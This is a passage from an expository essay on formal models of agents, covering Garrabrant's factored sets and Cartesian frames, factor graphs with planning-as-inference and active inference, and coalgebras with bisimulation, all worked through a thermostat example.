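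A partition divides the worlds into groups, called parts, so that each world is in exactly one part. It corresponds to a question, and its parts to the answers. A factorisation is a set of partitions, called factors, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each factor always leaves exactly one world. The factors work like coordinates. "Is the room cold now?" and "What kind of spell is it?" together factorise the six worlds. "Is the room cold now?" and "Will it be warm next?" do not, because a room that is cold now and warm next could be in a mild or an ordinary spell. A set of six worlds has 61 factorisations, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹. If the number of worlds is prime, the only factorisation has a single factor, corresponding to the question "Which world is the actual one?"

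The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the partition's value. The history of the next temperature contains both the present temperature and the spell. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One partition is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also contains at least one more factor. The present temperature is therefore strictly before the next one.

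Garrabrant's talk illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the cells of the starting board, a cell's history contains nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. Histories grow with time, much like the region of space that could have influenced an event.

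"Is the room cold now?" (*R*) and "Is the heater on?" (*H*) divide the six worlds in the same way, so they are the same partition, and a factored set can't distinguish which of them the next temperature (*N*) depends on. Garrabrant accepts this, and told AXRP that variables have no reality beyond their information content. By the sameness test, factored sets are much coarser here than causal diagrams, which keep *R* and *H* apart. To separate them, the modeller has to add a factor, such as whether the heater's switch is working or jammed on, which makes twelve worlds. The heater's history then contains the temperature and the switch, and the next temperature's history contains all three factors, which restores the order *R*, *H*, *N*.

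The extra factor also gives a meaning to holding the heater on. Changing a single factor and keeping the others always leads to exactly one world, but the heater's setting is not a factor. The heater could be on because the room is cold or because the switch has jammed. The next temperature depends on these causes only through whether the heater is on, so it is the same whichever cause the modeller changes. Garrabrant calls the heater's setting counterfactable relative to the next temperature. The forum post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* describes a variable that fails this condition. Raising either kind of cholesterol, LDL or HDL, raises a patient's total cholesterol, but the effect on heart disease depends on which kind is raised.

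### Orthogonality and probability

Histories involve no probabilities, but a theorem connects the two. A probability distribution fits a factored set if the factors are independent, so that each world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Garrabrant proved that partitions *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given a partition *Z* exactly when they are independent given *Z* in every distribution that fits. Independence here means that for all parts *x*, *y* and *z*,

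P(*x* and *z*) × P(*y* and *z*) = P(*x* and *y* and *z*) × P(*z*).

Orthogonality given *Z* needs a new definition of history, because learning one answer can link factors that were separate. For example, if we know that the room will be warm next and that it is warm now, so the heater is off, we can infer that the spell is mild. The history of a partition given an event is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. First, within the event, those factors determine the answer to the partition's question. Second, combining those factors' values from one world in the event with the remaining factors' values from another always gives a world in the event. When the event is "warm next", it includes a world with a warm room in a mild spell and one with a cold room in an ordinary spell. Combining the temperature from the first with the spell from the second gives a warm room in an ordinary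 spell, which will be cold next. The history of the present temperature given this event must therefore include the spell too. *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* if, for every part of *Z*, their histories given that part do not overlap.

To prove the theorem, Garrabrant turns each event into a polynomial, with one term for each world and one symbol for each part. If the equation above holds for every distribution that fits, it also holds for the polynomials. Polynomials break down into irreducible factors in only one way, as whole numbers do into primes, so the histories cannot overlap.

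### Inferring order from two bits

Suppose someone repeatedly observes two bits with these frequencies:

| | Second bit 0 | Second bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit 0 | 1% | 9% |
| First bit 1 | 81% | 9% |

In a causal diagram containing only these two bits, the table does not determine the direction of the arrow, because either direction can reproduce the table exactly. If the arrow runs from the first bit to the second, the first bit is 0 in 10% of cases, and the second differs from it 90% of the time. If the arrow runs the other way, the second bit is 0 in 82% of cases, and the first bit is 0 with probability 1/82 when the second is 0 and 1/2 when the second is 1.

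Factored sets treat whether the bits match as a variable on the same footing as either bit. This variable is the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Both bits are 0 in 1% of cases and both are 1 in 9%, so they match in 10%. The first bit is 0 in 10% of cases, and it is 0 with a match in 1%, which is 10% of 10%. The other three combinations also multiply out, so the first bit is independent of the match. The second bit is not independent of the match, because it is 0 with a match in 1% of cases and independence would require 8.2%.

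Call the first bit *A*, the second *B* and the match *M*. The proof that *A* comes before *B* has four steps:

1. *A* and *M* are independent, so treat them as orthogonal. Their histories share no factor.
2. Anyone who knows *B* and *M* can work out *A*, so every factor in *A*'s history is in the history of *B* or of *M*. By step 1, none is in *M*'s, so all of them are in *B*'s.
3. Anyone who knows *A* and *B* can work out *M*, so by the same reasoning *M*'s history is also contained in *B*'s.
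4. *M* varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in *B*'s history but not in *A*'s, so *A* is strictly before *B*.

This holds for every factored set that could lie behind the four observed worlds, including those with hidden factors.

Garrabrant suggests that the same argument can rank concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. It is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise, terms borrowed from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone could describe every symbol by number and grueness instead of number and colour. But if number and colour are the independent pair, colour comes before grueness, which is a reason to treat colour as more basic.

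Step 1 is the weak point, because the theorem concerns every distribution that fits a factored set, whereas the observer has only one. Suppose the second bit was really generated first, with the probabilities above. The first bit would then be independent of the match only by coincidence, and changing the 82% to 70% would destroy the independence. The inference therefore assumes that independences are not coincidences, as Pearl's does. This assumption must fail for two fair coins, because each coin is independent of the other and of whether they match, and treating all of these independences as orthogonality leads to a contradiction. *Factored space models* classifies the coins' independence from the match as accidental.

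A modeller who thought of adding *M* as a third variable could use Pearl's method to infer *A* → *B* ← *M*, because *A* and *M* are independent of each other but not of *B*. Factored sets give the modeller a reason to consider *M* in the first place. Inferring a direction from two binary variables was not new, and *Factored space models* cites earlier work that did so. In the talk that MIRI published, Garrabrant concedes that Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order that factored sets cannot, though only by assuming more about the variables. It was also unclear in 2021 whether any procedure could always decide if a given order follows from a list of orthogonality facts.

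### Later work on levels of description

*Factored space models* shows how to convert causal diagrams into its formalism. Each variable's noise becomes a factor, and a variable's history consists of its own noise and the noise of every variable upstream. If a path of arrows leads from one variable to another, the first is therefore "before" the second. Pearl's graphical test for independence becomes what the paper calls structural independence, and the theorem about orthogonality generalises the standard theorem about that test.

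Other researchers have kept the diagrams and used causal abstraction, the theory that Jørgensen and colleagues applied to the actor and critic, to map between them. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) measures how far a coarse model falls short of being a valid abstraction of a detailed one. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which each mechanism in the coarse model must correspond to a piece of the detailed one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) comes closest to answering Garrabrant's complaint. It gives conditions under which an algorithm can use detailed data to recover the coarse variables and the causal model relating them, but the detailed variables must still be supplied.

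### Does "before" mean "causes"?

Suppose a weather station takes ten independent readings and sends three of them to a newspaper, which prints them without error. The printed figures depend on three factors and the station's full record depends on all ten, so the printed figures count as strictly before the record. Yet the newspaper got its figures from the record and printed them afterwards. If the station had sent all ten readings and the newspaper had lost seven, that loss of information would have moved the printed figures earlier.

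Garrabrant's view of variables offers a reply. If the printed figures are only the information they carry, they are the three readings, and it is reasonable to place three readings before all ten. Garrabrant told AXRP that a coarser description is never later than a more detailed description of the same thing. If the newspaper sometimes makes random misprints, the misprints add a factor of their own, and the printed figures no longer come before the record.

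This reply is consistent, but it gives up part of the ordinary idea of a cause. Someone who wants to know whether bribing the printer would change the station's record must distinguish the printed page from the readings, even if nobody has ever bribed the printer. A factored set can represent the bribe only if the modeller includes worlds where it happens. "Depends on fewer basic facts" is a safer reading of "before" than "causes". Garrabrant mostly writes about time, although the talk uses "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably.

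A second doubt is whether the direction of time comes from the modeller. In the Game of Life example, Garrabrant chose the starting cells as the factors. If the process were reversible, someone could choose the final cells instead, and the time order would be reversed. Data can sometimes settle the direction. For example, a machine might start with independent bits *A* and *M*, then replace *M* with *B* at the next step. The step is reversible because *A* and *B* determine *M*, but only the starting pair is independent, so only that pair can serve as the factors. If both bits started out fair, the later pair would be independent too, and the data would not settle the direction.

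### The boundary as a matrix

No factor in a factored set has to belong to an agent, whereas *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) centres on the division between agent and environment. A Cartesian frame is a matrix in which the rows are the agent's options, the columns are the possible states of the environment, and each cell contains the resulting world.

For the thermostat, let the options be to call for heat or not. The environment includes the spell and the heater, which may be working or broken. Each world records only the next temperature:

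| | Working, mild | Working, ordinary | Working, harsh | Broken, mild | Broken, ordinary | Broken, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for heat | warm | warm | cold | warm | cold | cold |
| Don't call | warm | cold | cold | warm | cold | cold |

Moving the heater inside the agent turns its condition into part of the agent's choice:

| | Mild | Ordinary | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, working | warm | warm | cold |
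| Call, broken | warm | cold | cold |
| Don't call, working | warm | cold | cold |
| Don't call, broken | warm | cold | cold |

Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of move internalising, and the reverse externalising. The thermostat is now a subagent of the larger agent, as a player is of a team. Their general operation needs only a grouping of the columns, not a separate list of spells. Here it would give nine columns instead of three, because the environment could then assign one spell to a working heater and another to a broken one.

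Two simpler operations delete parts of the matrix. Committing removes rows, as when the thermostat's owner sets it never to call for heat. Assuming removes columns, as when an engineer takes for granted that the heater works. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent arises from a larger agent by committing and then externalising, although either step may leave the agent unchanged.

They usually treat frames as equivalent if the only difference is duplicate rows or columns. In the first matrix, a broken heater in an ordinary spell gives the same column as any heater in a harsh spell, and removing duplicates leaves three columns. In the second matrix, three of the four rows are the same. Both matrices shrink to this one:

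| | Mild | Ordinary | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | warm | warm | cold |
| Don't heat | warm | cold | cold |

Moving the heater across the boundary therefore makes no difference. It would matter if each world also recorded whether the heater ran. The larger agent could then guarantee that the heater runs, but the thermostat alone could not, because its heater might be broken. Whether two boundaries count as different depends on how much detail the modeller puts into the worlds.

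### Free choice, finiteness and the set of worlds

A Cartesian frame assumes that the agent can freely choose any row. This is odd both for the larger agent, which can choose that its heater be broken, and for the thermostat, which follows a fixed rule. A modeller could include the present temperature in the environment and make each row a rule for responding to it. Committing to the thermostat's actual rule would then leave one row and no choice. A frame represents what an agent could bring about, and leaves open which option it will take. Garrabrant and colleagues' version also has no probabilities, so it cannot express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. They leave that to future work.

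Every row must also be compatible with every column. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box behind. Garrabrant and colleagues write this as a two-by-two matrix, with the agent's choices as rows and money or no money as columns. In two of the four cells, the predictor was wrong. If the predictor is never wrong, a modeller can replace both columns with one that represents how it responds to choices. This makes the matrix accurate, but the modeller must settle how the prediction depends on the choice before drawing it.

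Factored sets do not give the agent a special status. Garrabrant notes that a factored set with two factors, together with a map to a set of worlds, is in effect a Cartesian frame without the labels "agent" and "environment". Factored sets can also define observation. An agent's choice counts as observing a fact if the choice cannot affect whether the fact holds and, when the fact does not hold, cannot affect anything the agent cares about. Suppose a thermostat's setting for cold rooms and its setting for warm rooms are separate factors. The setting for cold rooms observes that the room is cold, because it has no effect on the present temperature and, if the room is warm now, no effect on the next temperature.

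In return, factored sets require factors that vary independently, and the main results require a finite set of worlds. Cartesian frames can be infinite, but with infinitely many factors, a question may have no history, meaning no smallest set of factors that settles it. For example, in an endless series of coin tosses, any finite number of tosses can be left out without affecting whether infinitely many land heads, so no smallest set of tosses settles that question. This matters for physics, where Garrabrant hopes to treat time as continuous. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem about independence still holds when there are finitely many factors, even if each has infinitely many parts.

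Both proposals also need a set of worlds at the start. Garrabrant claims only to assume less than Pearl, which is fair because a set of worlds can be divided into variables in many ways, and the data may favour one of them. Hidden factors can also add distinctions that the observed worlds do not contain. But a modeller cannot ask about the jammed switch without including worlds in which the heater is on and the room is warm, and including them means having already decided that the heater is more than a copy of the room's temperature.

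## What changes when an agent is written as a factor graph?

Causal diagrams and factored sets both put variables in an order. A factor graph has no built-in order, only one function split into a product of smaller ones, called factors. For one step of the thermostat, the function gives the probability of each combination of present temperature (*R*), heater setting (*H*) and next temperature (*N*), and it splits into three tables:

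- *a*(*R*) is the probability of each present temperature, which in the long run is 8/17 for cold and 9/17 for warm.
- *b*(*R*, *H*) is the thermostat's rule, with a 1 for cold and on, a 1 for warm and off, and zeros elsewhere.
- *c*(*H*, *N*) is the room's response, with the familiar 0.9 and 0.2 for warm.

In 2001, Kschischang, Frey and Loeliger described the sum-product algorithm, a general method for computing with such products. It works through the graph one factor at a time, multiplying each factor's table by the results from neighbouring factors, summing over the variables it no longer needs, and passing the result on as a message. Suppose someone sees that the room has become warm and wants to know whether the heater was on. The message reaching *H* from the thermostat's side is 8/17 for on and 9/17 for off. The message from the room's side is 0.9 for on and 0.2 for off. Multiplying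 the two and rescaling gives a probability of 0.8 that the heater was on.

Because of the split, the algorithm needs only one small update per step, even though there are about a million possible temperature sequences over 20 steps. The answers are exact if the graph has no loops. Otherwise they are approximate, and the messages may never converge.

### Joining edges

Most work on agents uses Forney-style factor graphs, in which nodes are factors and edges are variables. A variable that appears in only one factor is a half-edge, connected to a node at only one end (*A Factor Graph Approach to Automated Design of Bayesian Signal Processing Algorithms*, 2018). The thermostat by itself is the node *b* with half-edges for *R* and *H*, which are its interface. The room is the node *c* with half-edges for *H* and *N*. Joining the two half-edges for *H* composes the thermostat with the room. An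 edge has only two ends, so if a fuel bill also depends on *H*, the modeller adds an equality node, which forces the edges connected to it to carry the same value.

After joining two pieces, a modeller can draw a box around them and sum over the variables inside. *Partition Functions of Normal Factor Graphs* (2011) calls this "closing the box". Closing the box around the thermostat and the room leaves a table from *R* to *N* with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, which fitted both the heated room and the air-conditioned one. By the sameness test, two closed boxes are the same if their outer tables agree, and two open graphs represent the same function if their products agree.

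Factor graphs make it easy, perhaps too easy, to join edges. Benthall and Lujan's rule stopped two engineers from joining their models of the heater and the cooler, but a factor graph connects both models' tables for the next temperature through an equality node and multiplies them. With both machines on, the joined graph makes the room warm with probability 0.32, while the example gives 0.6. Joining the models also changes the probabilities of the switch settings. If each switch was equally likely to be on or off beforehand, the joined graph puts the probability that the heater is on at only 0.22, before any observation. Both tables include the room's behaviour with everything off, so the product counts that behaviour twice. Dividing it out once gives a 0.65 probability of a warm room with both machines on, the same guess as multiplying the odds.

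The table *c* also doesn't mark *H* as the cause and *N* as the effect. Observing a variable adds a factor that clamps it to the observed value. If the modeller clamps *H* to "on" and leaves the thermostat's rule in place, the algorithm infers that the room was cold. To represent somebody holding the heater on, the modeller must remove the rule before clamping *H*, and the graph alone doesn't show which factor to remove.

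### Choosing by inferring

Planning as inference treats a goal as if it were an observation. The planner fixes the desired outcome and infers which action would have preceded it. For the thermostat, this means replacing the rule *b* with a table that makes both settings equally likely, then clamping *N* to "warm". The probability of "on" is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

An agent that maximised expected utility would switch the heater on with probability 1. If the device instead chose at random with the inferred probabilities, the room would be warm with probability 0.77, not 0.9.

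The figure of 0.82 is the share of warm outcomes that would follow "on" if someone set the heater by tossing a fair coin. It doesn't measure how confident the device is that switching on is best, since the device can be certain of that from the tables.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows how much this difference can matter. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1, and a second gives either 2 every round or −2 every round, but the agent doesn't know which. The rest give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent with enough rounds ahead tries the second action once to find out, losing at most 3 compared with the first action. An agent that weights actions by the exponential of their expected reward gives the second action a low weight, because its expected reward is 0 if both possibilities are equally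 likely. With 100 actions, and a reward of 0.99 for the slightly worse ones, this agent tries the second action on about 0.4% of rounds, because the distribution that these methods call a posterior does not track what the agent is unsure about.

### Getting back to maximisation

The general method appears in Sergey Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. (This is not the Levine who wrote *Math for AI safety*.) It attaches a factor equal to exp(reward) to each step, so the inferred probability of a whole course of events is proportional to

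(its probability given the actions) × exp(total reward).

If actions have certain results, the course of events with the highest reward is the most probable. If results are random, the inference becomes too optimistic. Suppose one heater always brings a reward of 2, while another brings 4 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Their average rewards are 2 and 0.8. But their weights are e² ≈ 7.4 and 0.2e⁴ + 0.8 ≈ 11.7, so inference gives the second heater a probability of 0.61, and picking the most probable action would still select it. Given that choice, the inferred probability of getting the reward is 0.93 instead of 0.2, as if the agent could partly control its luck.

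Sergey Levine corrects this by freezing the dynamics, which means forcing the inferred probabilities of events to equal the real ones, so that only the choice of action can adjust. A second change divides all rewards by a number α, called the temperature. As α shrinks, differences in reward count for more. If warmth is worth 1 and cold is worth 0, the thermostat switches on with these probabilities:

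| α | Dynamics not frozen | Dynamics frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.999 |

Lowering the temperature alone never gets past 0.82. Recovering maximisation takes both changes.

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) describes what is missing more generally. Each standard kind of inference maximises the sum of a term that depends on the factors, which is the same for all of them, and an entropy (a measure of uncertainty), which differs. For ordinary inference, the entropy includes uncertainty about both the action and the next state, while for planning it includes only uncertainty about the next state given the present state and action. Leaving out the action's entropy turns the sum over actions in each backward message into a maximum. With "warm" clamped, the thermostat's message becomes the larger of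 0.9 and 0.2, and the heater goes on for certain. For graded rewards, a risk parameter must also shrink towards zero.

They tested the idea on 5,000 small random planning problems. Their approximate planning algorithm made the best choices when outcomes were very random. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact versions of two older kinds of inference did better. The theory predicts this, because those kinds of inference agree with planning when nothing is random.

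Choice can therefore be a kind of inference, but only after someone has specified which variables the agent controls, because the graph does not contain this information. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, observe that actions, states and observations all enter the standard calculation "symmetrically". By their account, a modeller has to supply the graph, the role of each variable and the entropy terms. A causal influence diagram shows variables' roles by drawing decisions as squares.

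### Preferences as probabilities

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed from the free energy principle. It describes an agent as minimising one quantity, variational free energy. Let *p* be the agent's model, *y* what it observes, *x* what it wants to know, and *q* its current belief about *x*. Then

*F*[*q*] = average under *q* of [log *q*(*x*) − log *p*(*x*, *y*)] = KL[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *y*)] − log *p*(*y*).

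KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The last term does not depend on *q*, so Bayes' rule gives the best belief. For the observer who sees a warm room and wonders whether the heater is on, believing "on" with probability 0.8 gives a free energy of 0.64, while a probability of 0.5 gives 0.86. Message passing is one way to minimise *F*. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes how the sum-product rules follow from a version of *F* that uses only local beliefs, one for each node and edge.

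Planning needs a second quantity, because the agent has not yet observed the future. The modeller writes the agent's preferences as a probability distribution p̂ over states, usually proportional to exp(reward). In the version that Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, use, the expected free energy of a plan *u* is

*G*(*u*) = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

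- Risk is KL[*q*(*x* | *u*) ‖ p̂(*x*)], the distance between the states the agent expects under the plan and the states it prefers.
- Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state it was in and how the world worked.
- Novelty is the amount the agent expects to learn about unknown features of the world.

The thermostat has a perfect sensor and nothing to learn, so only risk matters. If the preference distribution assigns "warm" a probability of 0.9, switching the heater on has a risk of 0, because the heater produces that same distribution, and leaving it off has a risk of 1.36. If the probability is 0.55, the risks are 0.29 for on and 0.26 for off, so the agent leaves the heater off even though it prefers warmth. This happens because a mild preference is partly a preference for variety, and the heater makes the room too predictable.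 An agent that used the logarithm of p̂ as its utility and maximised the average would switch the heater on in both cases.

### Experiments with message passing

Researchers used to minimise expected free energy by comparing plans one at a time or by searching a tree of them. The first version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), by Bert de Vries and others, proved that minimising ordinary variational free energy can achieve the same result if the modeller adds extra factors called epistemic priors. One favours actions that leave more states possible, which partly cancels the ordinary calculation's bias towards predictability. Another favours states that produce clear observations. A third, for models with unknown features, favours observations the agent would learn from. These factors and the agent's current beliefs depend on each other.

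In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025) dealt with the circularity by recomputing the first two priors between rounds of message passing. In a grid where the shortest path ran through treacherous squares, their agent took a longer route and earned an average reward of 1.00. An agent without the priors took the short route and averaged 0.22. In a small maze with a locked door and a hidden key, the agent with the priors averaged 0.92 and the one without them averaged 0.82.

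The 2026 paper by Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues rewrote the priors as entropy terms and showed that the result still wasn't planning. It also needed the correction that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had found. They compared five methods over 1,000 episodes each:

| Method | Frozen Lake (success) | RockSample (average reward) | Wumpus World (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message passing | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
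| Planning correction added | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and risk corrections | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| The 2025 method | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, the agent can switch on a scanner that stays on and shows where the holes are. In RockSample, each check gives one noisy reading of whether a rock is worth collecting. Only the full method checked any rocks, and the others went straight to the exit for a reward of 1. The 2025 method had no novelty term, so it assigned no value to a reading that only provided information about the rocks.

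The planning correction mattered much more in a larger version of the locked-door maze than it seems to in this table. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries found that ordinary inference succeeded in 4% of episodes there, and inference with the correction in 89%. Adding the information-seeking priors instead of the correction also gave 89%. The agent came across the key and the door as it moved around, so it didn't need to seek out information.

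In a simpler maze, a reward lies in the left or right arm, and a cue below the junction reveals which. The agent with epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. The two methods without these priors never visited the cue, and they found the reward about half the time. However, an ordinary reward maximiser would also visit the cue if it could consider the plan "look, then go where the cue points". The two failing methods could not, because their plans didn't let later actions depend on what the cue showed. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that an ideal planner already takes its future observations into account, but the computation required grows exponentially with how far it looks ahead. The experiments therefore support the information terms as a substitute that takes less computation, but they don't show that an agent must value information for its own sake.

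### One kind of symbol for everything

A factor graph requires only a list of variables and a single function over all of them that splits into factors. It doesn't distinguish preferences from forecasts. A factor on *N* with 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold could be a preference for warmth or a forecast of a warm room, and ordinary inference gives the heater a 0.76 probability of being on in either case. That is a reasonable guess about a heater that someone else controls, but a forecast of warmth is a poor reason to turn the heating on. Once a modeller has multiplied goals and beliefs together, nobody can separate them from the product alone, so a drone with a bad goal can look the same as one with a bad map.

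The agent and its surroundings also look alike in the graph. The nodes *b* and *c* are both squares with two edges, and a modeller can draw a box around either or both. Researchers in active inference usually mark the agent's boundary with a Markov blanket, a set of variables given which the inside is independent of the outside.

De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, sees this uniformity as the main attraction. Engineers usually build a robot's perception, learning, planning and control as separate systems with separate objectives. If all four minimise one quantity on one graph, the same small operation can run throughout it. Each node can update when a message arrives, so a robot footballer that is short of time or power can act on whatever it has computed so far. De Vries also argues that, under suitable conditions, a group of connected agents, such as a football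 team, can be described as one larger agent of the same kind. Sergey Levine makes the more modest case that the many existing tools for approximate inference can be used for control when an agent is written this way.

These are good engineering reasons, although de Vries offers no benchmark comparisons. The June 2026 method also still needs hand-tuned damping to converge, and there is no proof that it always will. The reasons give weaker support to the idea that goals really are a kind of belief. De Vries starts from Richard Cox's 1946 argument that any consistent way of handling degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. That argument is about how likely statements are to be true, and it gives no reason to treat a wish as a degree of belief.

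The free energy principle offers a different reason. An organism that stays alive keeps returning to a limited range of states, so the states it usually occupies can stand in for the ones it prefers. This is plausible for body temperature, but less so for a device that does its job badly. The thermostat's room is warm on 53% of steps. If the thermostat's preference distribution assigned warm that same probability, minimising risk at the next step would mean leaving the heater off.

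## What does a coalgebra keep of an agent, and what does it discard?

A factor graph uses one kind of symbol for goals and forecasts. A coalgebra has no symbol for a goal at all. It consists of a set of states *S* and a map *S* → *F*(*S*), which gives what an observer can see in each state and what comes next. *F* is a functor that fixes the type of behaviour in advance. Three common types are:

| System | Map | What each state determines |
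|---|---|---|
| Moore machine | *S* → *O* × *S*ᴵ | One output, and a next state for each input |
| Markov chain | *S* → *P*(*S*) | The probability of each next state |
| Partially observable Markov decision process | *S* → *P*(*O*) × *P*(*S*)ᴬ | The probability of each observation and, for each action, the probability of each next state |

Here *O* is the set of outputs, *S*ᴵ is the set of functions from inputs to states, and *P*(*S*) is the set of probability distributions over *S*. Decision processes usually also have rewards, but *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) leaves them out of the map. The room in the running example is such a decision process, with a perfect sensor and the heater's setting as the action. *F* can also be a polynomial functor, as in Smithe's *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2023), which uses these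 functors for systems with inputs and outputs.

A Moore machine shows its output before it receives the next input. The thermostat had no state when it was modelled as a rule from readings to settings, but as a Moore machine it needs two states, *on* and *off*, to hold its setting until the next reading. "Cold" takes it to *on* and "warm" takes it to *off*. In a Mealy machine, *S* → (*O* × *S*)ᴵ, the output can depend on the input just received, so a thermostat of that type needs only one state. The number of states a device needs therefore depends partly on the type the modeller picks.

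### A thermostat that counts

Suppose a second thermostat follows the same rule but also records whether it has taken an even or an odd number of readings. It has four states:

| State | Output | After "cold" | After "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, even | on | on, odd | off, odd |
| on, odd | on | on, even | off, even |
| off, even | off | on, odd | off, odd |
| off, odd | off | on, even | off, even |

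A homomorphism is a step-preserving map φ from the states of one coalgebra to the states of another. For Moore machines, *s* and φ(*s*) must have the same output, and if an input takes *s* to *t*, it must take φ(*s*) to φ(*t*). The map that forgets the count is a homomorphism from the four-state thermostat to the two-state one.

A bisimulation, which is more general, is a relation between the states of two machines. Related states must have the same output, and every input must take them to related states. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. Relating each of the four states to the plain state with the same setting meets both conditions, so the two thermostats are bisimilar.

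*Kleene Algebra* (2025) explains that the more general notion is necessary because two coalgebras can behave alike even if there is no homomorphism between them in either direction. An example is a thermostat that counts its readings in twos and another that counts in threes. If both are on, two cold readings return only the first to the state it was in, and three return only the second.

Merging bisimilar states produces a smaller machine with the same behaviour. Merging reduces the four-state thermostat to the original two-state one and discards the count, but it keeps any memory that affects behaviour. For example, a thermostat that switches on only after two cold readings in a row has two off states. They are not bisimilar, because one more cold reading would turn the heater on from one but not from the other.

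The final coalgebra of a type, if it exists, contains every possible behaviour of that type. Each coalgebra of the type has exactly one homomorphism into it, which sends each state to its behaviour. For Moore machines, a behaviour is a function that assigns an output to every finite list of inputs. The state *on* maps to the function that outputs "on" for the empty list and for any list ending in "cold", and "off" for all other lists. The states "on, even" and "on, odd" also map to this function.

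If an observer can see nothing, all behaviours are the same. The final coalgebra for Markov chains has only one element, so the heated room, modelled as a chain without outputs, is equivalent to a chain with any other probabilities. To distinguish them, the modeller must make the temperature an output.

### Three boilers

Sameness is harder to define for random systems. Suppose an observer checks three boilers every morning. Boiler A tosses a fair coin each morning to decide whether to run. Boiler B tosses its coin the evening before and stores the result. Boiler C tossed a coin once, on the day it was installed, and has followed that result every morning since.

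No two of these boilers have bisimilar states. Boiler A's only state does not determine the morning's output, whereas each state of B or C does. An outside observer, however, could not tell A from B. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (Baltieri and Virgo, 2026) describes the usual remedy of replacing the machine's states with probability distributions over them. For Moore machines, the new machine averages over the old states at each step, and its behaviour is the probability of each current output after each list of inputs. All three boilers run with probability 0.5 on any given morning, so they become equivalent. This equivalence is too coarse for an agent that learns from what it sees, because C runs on two consecutive mornings with probability 0.5, while A and B do so with probability 0.25.

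Baltieri and Virgo prove that the same construction gives a better answer for random Mealy machines, in which the output and the next state have a joint distribution. The construction splits this distribution into the probability of each output and, by Bayes' rule, a distribution over next states given each output. After one morning on which C runs, the observer's distribution moves from half and half to certainty. A behaviour now gives the probability of every history of outputs, and no output can depend on later inputs.

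| Standard | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimilar states | different | different |
| Same probabilities on each morning | same | same |
| Same probabilities for whole histories | same | different |

The choice matters for a dispute in neuroscience about whether a brain that predicts its surroundings must become a copy of them. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* agrees with those who say it need only predict the same observations. The paper rejects requiring bisimilar states as too strict, and it rejects comparing beliefs with the observations averaged out, because nothing observable is left and all beliefs become equivalent. It then turns to the averaging standard in the middle row of the table. But by that standard, a brain that modelled boiler C as boiler A would have a perfect model, even though it would never learn to expect C to go on running. The standard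 based on histories avoids this problem.

### Endless games and beliefs about beliefs

Induction builds objects from a base case. Coinduction, its counterpart for coalgebras, describes an object by what it shows now and what it turns into next. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the example of a tree with no leaves, which has no base case. Samson Abramsky and Viktor Winschel applied coinduction to infinite games. They proved that certain strategies are equilibria at every point of a game without assuming that players discount distant payoffs, an assumption commonly used to make infinite games tractable.

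*A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics for Strategic Games* (Blumensath and Winschel, 2017) builds games out of smaller pieces called processes. A process takes a state and an input, and either stops with a result or moves to a new state and gives an output. Cascading sends one process's output into another, and feedback returns a process's output to it as an input at the next step. The thermostat and the room each need only one state here, because the setting depends only on the reading and the next temperature depends only on the setting. Cascading them gives a process from one temperature to the next. Adding feedback then creates a state that belongs to the connection rather than to either part, because the loop has to store the last temperature.

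In this framework, a game is a process that takes one action from each player as input. The room with a heater and a cooler is an example, so the modeller has to supply the value 0.6 for when both machines are on as part of the game. A player's strategy is another process, whose state is the player's knowledge. Fixing some players' strategies leaves a smaller game for the others.

Players also have beliefs about each other's beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi represented these with types. Each of player 1's types has a probability distribution over player 2's actions and types, and vice versa:

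*T*₁ → *P*(*A*₂ × *T*₂) and *T*₂ → *P*(*A*₁ × *T*₁).

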